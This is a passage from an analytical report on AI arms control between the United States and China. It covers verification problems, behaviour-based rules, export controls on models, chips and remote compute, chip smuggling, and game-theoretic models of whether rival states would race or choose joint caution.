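Only the cost of a new site clearly suggests that AI falls outside the dead zone. Most conversion work happens after training and on other computers, so an inspector at the data centre would not see it even if it took longer than the table suggests. The Pentagon, for example, needed about half a year to move its classified work off Claude. In a quick coding, Vaynman and Volpe also placed semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone. They left both out of their data because states had little to gain from limiting them and including them would have made the theory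 look stronger than it was.

An inspector could tell whether such a site was doing military work only by finding out what the chips were computing. That could expose the developer's most valuable methods, its customers and any secret government projects. *The Manhattan Trap* applies the same theory and likewise concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds an economic reason for pessimism. Even if governments overcame their military rivalry, companies would still have commercial reasons to build more capable AI, and an agreement among companies to slow down would not stop armed forces from pushing ahead. Earlier arms control efforts mostly faced only one of these pressures.

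### How firm is the prediction?

Data centres draw so much power that they are easy to find, even though their purpose is hard to identify. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Inspectors could enforce this rule without knowing whether a run was military.

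A rule covering all large AI training runs would solve part of the verification problem, but only by treating civilian and military AI alike. Inspectors would only have to measure each run's size, whereas a rule against military runs would require them to identify each run's purpose. If the rule capped large runs rather than just requiring developers to declare them, it would also hold back models meant for medicine or office work.

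Daley warns that monitors could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Fearing this, each side would release less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and prompt demands for more access. Better analytical tools might not help, because they would also let a rival infer more from whatever data it received. Whether technical methods can break this cycle is a question for the separate literature on verification.

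A limit on large training runs would also not cover much of military AI. The small models that guide Ukrainian drones don't require such runs. Daley notes that more efficient algorithms let developers get more from a permitted run, and that some models gain new abilities by using more computation when they answer. He therefore treats training compute as a useful near-term warning sign, not a permanent measure of what a model can do.

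Researchers disagree about how much governments can change this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Baker's view that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips, and Hickey's argument that states should make civilian and military AI easier to tell apart. Rockets give Hickey some support, since civilian and military ones became easier to tell apart within a decade. But armies put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and the benefit to arms control was accidental. States would probably need a similar self-interested reason to keep military AI separate. Secrecy is one such reason, but armed forces still rely on commercial models.

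Vaynman and Volpe also hold other factors equal, so they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate. Politics can change the result in either direction. States sometimes sign agreements they cannot check, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. Later talks on adding inspections to the convention failed, which Daley attributes partly to ordinary disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The three clear failures in the dead zone suggest that a treaty on military AI would be harder to reach than one on missiles, even between governments that both wanted it, but they are too few to prove that AI's problems are insurmountable.

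### Rules on behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states should focus more on what others do than on what they own. Observers then need to see only the effects of an action. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach by restricting the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, where it was easiest to observe. According to Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, every major arms control agreement since the early 1970s has included a promise not to interfere with the satellites that check compliance. The promise leaves both sides free to possess weapons that could destroy those satellites.

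Governments have recently tried the approach on anti-satellite weapons. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies stopped arguing about which space objects count as weapons and began to identify responsible behaviour. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) records that 37 states had made the pledge by October 2023.

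The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes a State Department statement calling the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Bateman had explained why two years earlier, noting that a state may be able to hide a weapon but not the debris from a test.

The pledge also restricts much less than the failed treaties would have. Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that its wording does not entirely rule out developing the weapons. China and Russia voted against a UN resolution supporting the idea, and India abstained, so three of the four countries that have carried out destructive tests did not support it. Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests have little military value because a state can prove the technology through missile defence tests and simulations.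 If so, the United States gave up little by making the pledge.

Moreover, violations of a rule on behaviour come to light only after they have happened. China was known to be responsible for the debris from its 2007 anti-satellite missile test, but nobody could clean it up. The test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

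For AI, the approach would work best where an action has visible effects and it is clear who carried it out. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is visible, although the attacker may deny it. A rule that a human must approve every air strike would be much harder to check, because the damage looks the same whether or not a human approved the strike. The major military powers have resisted stricter rules in this area, and bidt's *The challenges of regulating dual-use technologies in arms control* reports that the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons has so far failed. Vaynman and Volpe think the risk of learning about violations too late may be tolerable. That is plausible for a limited cyberattack but much less so for an attack on a rival's nuclear command system, which might leave no time to respond.

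### Defining a weapon by intent and effect

Gupta and Reddie object to American rules that use training compute to decide which AI is dangerous, because small systems can be effective weapons. They instead define AI as weaponised when someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make such effects much easier to achieve. A system also qualifies if it is immediately capable of these things, whatever its developer intended.

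The proposal borrows from the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review a new weapon's effects and likely use as well as its physical make-up. Independent testers would measure what AI systems can do. They might test whether a model can write working exploits in a sealed environment, or recognise military targets when its sensors are failing. A drone's targeting model could count as a weapon under this test, however little compute went into it. A crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets.

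That exemption also leaves a gap, because it depends on retraining being difficult, and AI agents can now do much of the engineering. A crop model could pass the test and soon be turned into a targeting model. The definition may also miss routine military work. Gupta and Reddie include logistics and intelligence analysis when AI gives a force an asymmetric advantage, but exclude ordinary commercial efficiencies. An army that used a commercial model to do all its paperwork somewhat faster might gain a great deal without any single use meeting the definition.

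The definition has the opposite fault when applied to the most capable models. A frontier model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would qualify even if its only customer were a bank repairing its own website. The label would accurately describe the model's abilities, but it would not help a government restrict the army's use of the model without also restricting the bank's.

Gupta and Reddie designed their scheme for American regulators, and they acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to do well on the tests. Rival states would also struggle to test each other's systems, because testers need access to the model and neither the United States nor China is likely to hand its best one to the other.

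## What do export controls on AI achieve, and at what cost?

Export controls let a government restrict sales to a rival without a treaty or inspectors on the rival's soil, which makes them attractive when arms control looks hopeless. But licensing officials still have to judge whether an item will serve a military purpose, and with AI that is no easier for them than for arms inspectors.

### Models on a control list

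Countries with export controls usually keep one list of military items and another of dual-use ones. Each entry describes an item by its technical specifications, such as how precisely a machine tool can cut. When an exporter applies for a licence, officials look at the buyer and the intended use, then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Many countries take their entries from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that replaced CoCom in the 1990s.

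Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has examined how these lists apply to AI. A model, an algorithm or a set of training data may need a licence even if no entry mentions it. It can count as "software" or as "technology" (the information needed to develop, produce or use a product), and whether it needs a licence then depends on its connection to another item on the list.

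Export controls cover software that was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item, though countries differ in how strictly they apply this test. They cover technology only if it is "required" for the listed item to reach the performance that the entry describes. Brockmann thinks basic machine-learning algorithms would mostly not count as "required", even where the finished model needed a licence, because they have so many other uses.

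Export controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain. The exemption protects ordinary research and publishing, but it also lets developers largely remove a model from the controls by releasing its weights openly.

Governments can also use "catch-all" rules to control unlisted items based on how the customer plans to use them. The international standard covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that deliver them, and military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China is not under such an embargo, so this standard would not block the export of a general-purpose model to its army, although individual countries can set stricter rules.

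Enforcement is harder still, because models leave the country as uploads, which do not pass through customs. Authorities have to look for violations through audits and digital forensics, and according to Brockmann, some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

### One image model, twice

Suppose a European company trains a model to recognise everyday objects in photographs. The company then retrains a copy on thousands of drone pictures in which analysts have labelled tanks and radar vehicles, so that a foreign customer can use it in a targeting system, which is on the military list.

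| Test | General image model | Copy retrained on labelled targets |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed or modified" for a listed item? | No, because it was made for everyday objects | Probably, because the company adapted it for the targeting system |
| "Required" for a listed item's performance? | No, because many other models would do | Probably, if the system cannot recognise targets without this model or its training data |
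| In the public domain? | Yes, if the company publishes the weights | Unlikely, because arms makers tend to keep such work to themselves |
| Covered by a catch-all? | Only if the customer plans a prohibited use | The same rule applies, but the company could hardly plead ignorance of the use |

Brockmann treats the preparation of training data as evidence of intent, because whoever labels the data has to decide what the model should look for. An unlabelled aerial photograph could help a farmer or an artillery crew, but a photograph with a box around each radar vehicle is much less ambiguous. He also points out that many arms makers label their own data or commission it, which makes such cases easier to classify.

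The law works fairly well in this example because the company did the military work before it exported anything. The obvious workaround would be for the company to publish the general model and for the customer to label its own pictures and retrain the model at home, so that nothing on a control list crossed a border. The Zhousidun pictures of allied destroyers are the kind of material such a customer would use.

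Brockmann wants governments to specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons. He also suggests clearer guidance on the two tests, new list entries for sensitive products such as facial recognition, and military end-use rules that cover more high-risk destinations. These changes would help honest exporters but would do little to stop a customer from downloading a general model and adapting it. Brockmann accepts that controls cannot cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

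### Chips instead of models

The United States has mostly avoided these questions by controlling chips, which are physical goods. Very few factories can make the best ones. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls mainly target advanced AI, which needs enormous numbers of chips, rather than semiconductors themselves. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and a model in 2030 might take millions.

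This approach spares officials from classifying models, but it keeps chips from Chinese hospitals as well as from Chinese weapons laboratories.

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2023 it extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, extended them to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor.

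In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule to extend controls on AI chip exports to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Close allies could buy almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained cut off. In the large middle group, a company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2022, each year without a licence. Each country in the group could have the equivalent of up to 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

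The diffusion rule also put the unpublished weights of certain advanced models on the control list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule never took practical effect. India and Israel complained about their place in the middle group, companies also objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. When the bureau formally withdrew it in November 2026, it also removed the entry for model weights.

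The United States loosened its policy towards China for a while. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, which has more memory than the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not have to wait, and that China would get no more than half as many of the chips as the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment, and Chinese buyers had to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The chips were made in Taiwan but went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

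Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that by August China was admitting H200s only under its own import licences. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not say why.

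### Renting what you cannot buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent one abroad, for example by sending work to chips in Malaysia and collecting the results. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

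An interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the public can still comment, changed this on 19 November. Its authorship is unusual. The bureau's press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for all AI.)

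The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers before the rule came out have 90 days to get one.

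"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the limit treats linked data centres as one site. Chinese customers could still rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites, which might be enough to run models but would be a poor way to train a large one.

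The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian data centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import by filing monthly reports.

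Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that decides which videos or products to show people. The bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption tries to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones, but the chips that rank videos could also be used to train a model. Suppliers also have to check who owns their customers.

### How large is the gap?

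China has far less computing power than the United States, and its newest sites indicate the size of the gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI studied Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite pictures to estimate how much heat the buildings could get rid of. From this they estimated how much power the computers could use, and then how many of Huawei's chips were probably inside.

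Horinger's estimated capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but the researchers found none that were much larger.

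China has plenty of electricity for AI but not enough chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and that its best chip is about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's. In total, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. They expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030.

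Controls on equipment explain much of China's difficulty in making advanced AI chips. The densest chips require advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and China cannot buy these machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, is limited to an older generation of technology as a result. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024, as the main limit on how many chips Huawei can produce.

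The gap between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between the two companies, partly because Nvidia sells to much of the world and China has many Nvidia chips too. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Export controls are only one cause of this advantage. Wang notes that American laboratories also earn far more money to spend on chips.

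### The chips that got through

Smugglers have supplied a large part of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. The lower figure is based on indictments and press investigations, which account for nearly 300,000. Estimates above that depend on a judgement about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

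The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. US officials suspect it of passing some of the chips on to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The criminal investigation continues.

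Smuggling weakens the controls, but it also suggests that they work to some extent, because buyers would not pay middlemen and risk losing their goods if they could get enough chips legally. Smuggling routes shift when the rules change. In May 2025 analysts at the Carnegie Endowment noted that smuggling had appeared in South-East Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia. They predicted that a crackdown there would push it to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America, and the new list already includes Brazil.

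Renting computing power abroad may have become more important to Chinese AI companies than smuggling chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the remote-access rule. If it was even roughly right, the rule could deprive Chinese AI companies of more computing power than an end to smuggling would.

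Part of China's chip shortage is now its own government's choice. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That figure seems inconsistent with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would mean only $4,000 a chip, far below the market price. But if the figure is roughly right, Beijing has been holding back nearly as much computing power as smugglers delivered through 2025.

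Despite all this, Chinese developers make the world's best open-weight models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes their success to smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. He argues that American companies and officials moved against all three in November, so the next year should show how much Chinese developers depended on them. Some already say they don't need American hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

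### The case for the controls

Supporters argue that because military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI, a government that wants to slow a rival's armed forces has to slow the rival's AI as a whole. The bureau says that large amounts of computing power can train and run models for designing weapons, spying on computer networks and spreading disinformation. The rival's disadvantage may also grow. Parrack argues that as AI does more of the work of AI research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and experiments at once.

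The evidence supports the economic half of this argument better than the military half. China has much less computing power than it would like, but none of these estimates measures what its army can do. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the whole country had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of that would be more than twice the capacity of Horinger, and the government could reserve that much for the army if it made this a priority. Drones can run on small chips, and open-weight models are free to download. The controls should matter most for military work that needs huge amounts of computing power, such as running thousands of hacking agents at once.

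The other argument is that controls allow time for caution. A country with a comfortable lead can delay a risky model for more testing without falling behind. Wang estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Parrack thinks the compute advantage matters more than those months and makes it feasible to slow down, though he considers the objection that export controls might fail while the United States slows down. The evidence on computing power suggests that the time exists. Whether a government would use it for caution depends on incentives, which chip counts do not measure.

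### The case against

Critics object that the controls mostly harm people who have nothing to do with the army. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that surveillance, military-related work, recommender systems and unidentified uses together take about 32 per cent of China's AI computing power. Most of the rest presumably serves ordinary companies and their customers. The breakdown is largely guesswork, and its author calls this part the hardest to estimate, but it would have to be very wrong for the army to be the main user. Supporters can accept this and still reply that a civilian model may later have military uses.

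American companies also lose sales in China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in April that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States, quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but the lost sales are large, and buyers who get used to Huawei's chips and software may not come back.

The critics' most serious argument, that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, is partly right. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and Huawei has become central to China's AI industry. But a ban on chipmaking equipment slows self-sufficiency by limiting how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. If Epoch AI's projections hold, the second effect looks stronger until about 2030. After that, which effect is stronger depends largely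 on whether China learns to build its own lithography machines, which Somala and Bye do not expect before the end of the decade.

Selling China more chips now might not undo the effect of export controls. When Washington offered the H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry. Critics can fairly argue that four years of controls led Beijing to do this, though nobody can test what it would have done without them.

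The claim that controls erode trust is the hardest to test. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster describe the controls as part of an effort to limit China's ability to build frontier models for both military and civilian purposes, and Chinese officials have little reason to interpret them more charitably. American officials have also worried about China's reaction. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Yet the remote-access rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, and the meeting went ahead.

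Smuggling could make any later agreement harder to carry out. If the United States and China agreed to declare their chips, the owners of several hundred thousand smuggled chips would have good reason not to report them.

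## When would rival states prefer joint caution to a race?

Export controls can hold a rival back, but a government still has to decide how fast its own developers should go. The United States and China can each fear falling behind if they slow down to make their models safer and the other does not. The case for speed rests on this fear.

Dual use strengthens the fear by adding an economic motive to the military one. A state can give up a new missile and keep its factories and hospitals, but holding back its best AI models means losing economic growth as well as military strength. Its finance ministry therefore has as much reason to object as its army.

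Supporters of racing usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose predictions reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote him in *Against racing to AGI*. They disagree with him but explain the argument for racing, which is that whoever controls AGI first may be able to overpower everyone else, and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be.

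*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the argument for racing as a formula: a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues therefore always becomes less secure. But this is true by definition, because the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both states. The paper justifies the omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a more distant one. Once the risk of disaster is included, whether the two governments prefer joint caution to a race depends on how likely and how bad they think the disaster would be.

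### Armstrong's race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of a race that includes the risk of disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and otherwise causes a disaster.

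Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for µ = 2. At this value, dropping every precaution makes up for half the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

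| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages show what drives the risk, but they are not forecasts. The risk rises with more competitors, more enmity between them, and, to the researchers' surprise, more information about where each team stands. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front.

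There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra competitors reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins a race with many teams.

The warning about information also depends on each team choosing its precautions once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low and can keep to a safe pace without a regulator if it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last.

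In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments that watch each other for years resemble these firms more than Armstrong's teams, so Fudenberg and Koh's finding about secrecy is probably the better guide.

### Two states and a prize

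A smaller example, with illustrative numbers, shows the effect of sharing the gains. Two equally capable states each choose to race or to be cautious. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 1, unless a disaster (with probability p) leaves both with 0. If both race, the probability of disaster is the same and each state is equally likely to win. In either case, the winner must give the loser a share, b, of the prize. If both are cautious, each gets 0.5 without risk.

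A state that races against a cautious rival has an expected payoff of (1 − p)(1 − b). Joint caution is therefore stable only if this payoff is at most 0.5. With no sharing (b = 0), p must be at least 0.5. If the winner gives up 0.3 of the prize (b = 0.3), a p of about 0.29 is enough. The next table shows each state's expected payoff when p = 0.4.

| Choices | No sharing | Winner gives up 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
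| Both cautious | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| One races | Racer 0.6, cautious state 0 | Racer 0.42, cautious state 0.18 |
| Both race | 0.3 each | 0.3 each |

Without sharing, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.3 each instead of the 0.5 each would get if both were cautious. Sharing turns it into a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each be tempted to chase a hare. Each state now does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so joint caution and joint racing are both stable.

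The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma in 1978 as both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* recounts. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma" and not a prisoner's dilemma.

A state does not have to trust its rival completely to prefer caution. In the example, caution is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to be cautious. If b rises to 0.4, that threshold falls to 30 per cent, because a cautious state loses less if its rival races.

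All this assumes that the winner hands over the promised share. A state with a decisive lead could break its promise, and the loser could do little to enforce it. Dual use adds to the temptation, because chips or models given to the loser could strengthen its army. A rival that foresees this will treat b as zero, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Proposals for a joint laboratory are meant to avoid this problem by giving both sides a stake before either has won.

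The country that loses the race might receive some of the benefits even if the winner hasn't promised to share them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that the country that comes second still benefits from adopting AGI once the other has developed it. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, although countries may still choose to race.

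The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the probability of disaster from 0.4 to more than 0.64, a state in the sharing version would do best to be cautious even against a racer. Finally, the example assumes that states care about their own gains. A state that cared only about being ahead would race as long as the winner kept more than half the prize, because it would count a disaster that ruined both sides as a draw.

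### How much danger do the rivals see?

A 40 per cent chance of disaster is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 per cent in its model, based on surveys of AI researchers. At 15 per cent, the winner in the example would have to give up about 41 per cent of the prize to make joint caution stable.

However, 0 is a generous value for a disaster that might kill everyone. If states instead count it as a loss at least 2.3 times as large as the prize, joint caution is stable at a 15 per cent risk even without any sharing. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put the loss far higher, so the disagreement is mainly about whether governments believe in the risk at all.

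*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites polling figures, collected by an AI agent, which suggest that many Americans would prefer caution. In a February 2026 Pew poll, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly. In a poll the previous October, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity". Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for pacing, meaning slowing AI so that safety work can keep up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

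Such evidence matters only if it affects what governments do. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising worldwide, but they rely mostly on American polls, open letters and Western policy. The evidence on China is thinner and mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. But Roussel and colleagues note that the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. Neither the study nor the announcement shows how likely China's leaders think a disaster is.

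### Can the leader afford to slow down?

Supporters of export controls say that a large lead gives the leader time to be cautious, and both race models partly support this. In Armstrong's model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a large enough lead makes the leader completely safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is far enough ahead of safety research pauses until either the research or its rival catches up.

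But the state that is behind may not follow. Roussel and colleagues model two states, one of which may be ahead. A cautious state develops AI more slowly but avoids disaster if it wins, while a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If losing is worth nothing, a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, and the technology is fairly predictable, then by their formulas two equal states face a stag hunt.

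The outcome changes if one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both follow the same policy. That state now prefers caution even if its rival races. The laggard prefers to race, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The overall risk of disaster is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. The laggard becomes cautious only if a disaster would be about 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

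*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Unsafe development earned players more in every round but increased their own risk of losing everything. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Joint safety was therefore better once the risk passed about 13 per cent, but players who fell behind still turned to unsafe development. They had only points to lose, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to develop unsafely than of how a government would handle it.

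The United States also can't easily use its lead to be more cautious, because the lead belongs to several companies. One that stops to test its model may lose customers to another American company long before China catches up. This may be why Amodei called for pacing across the industry. The lead is also vulnerable to theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only level five would keep out a determined state.

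Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubt that the U.S. lead can last. Each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement, and China has plenty of skilled engineers, so they expect export controls to delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, conclude from China's progress that the United States should collaborate with it. Judging by chip figures since then, the delay could last until about 2030, which is a long time in AI. Even a temporary lead can give the leading country time to take precautions, provided it takes them before the lead is gone.

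NIPP, an American defence think tank, is more suspicious of China's position. It argues that China knows it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. If so, Chinese support for caution would not be good evidence that China fears a disaster. But a slowdown that both sides observed would preserve the American lead, so NIPP's objection depends on China cheating.

### Would the laggard attack?

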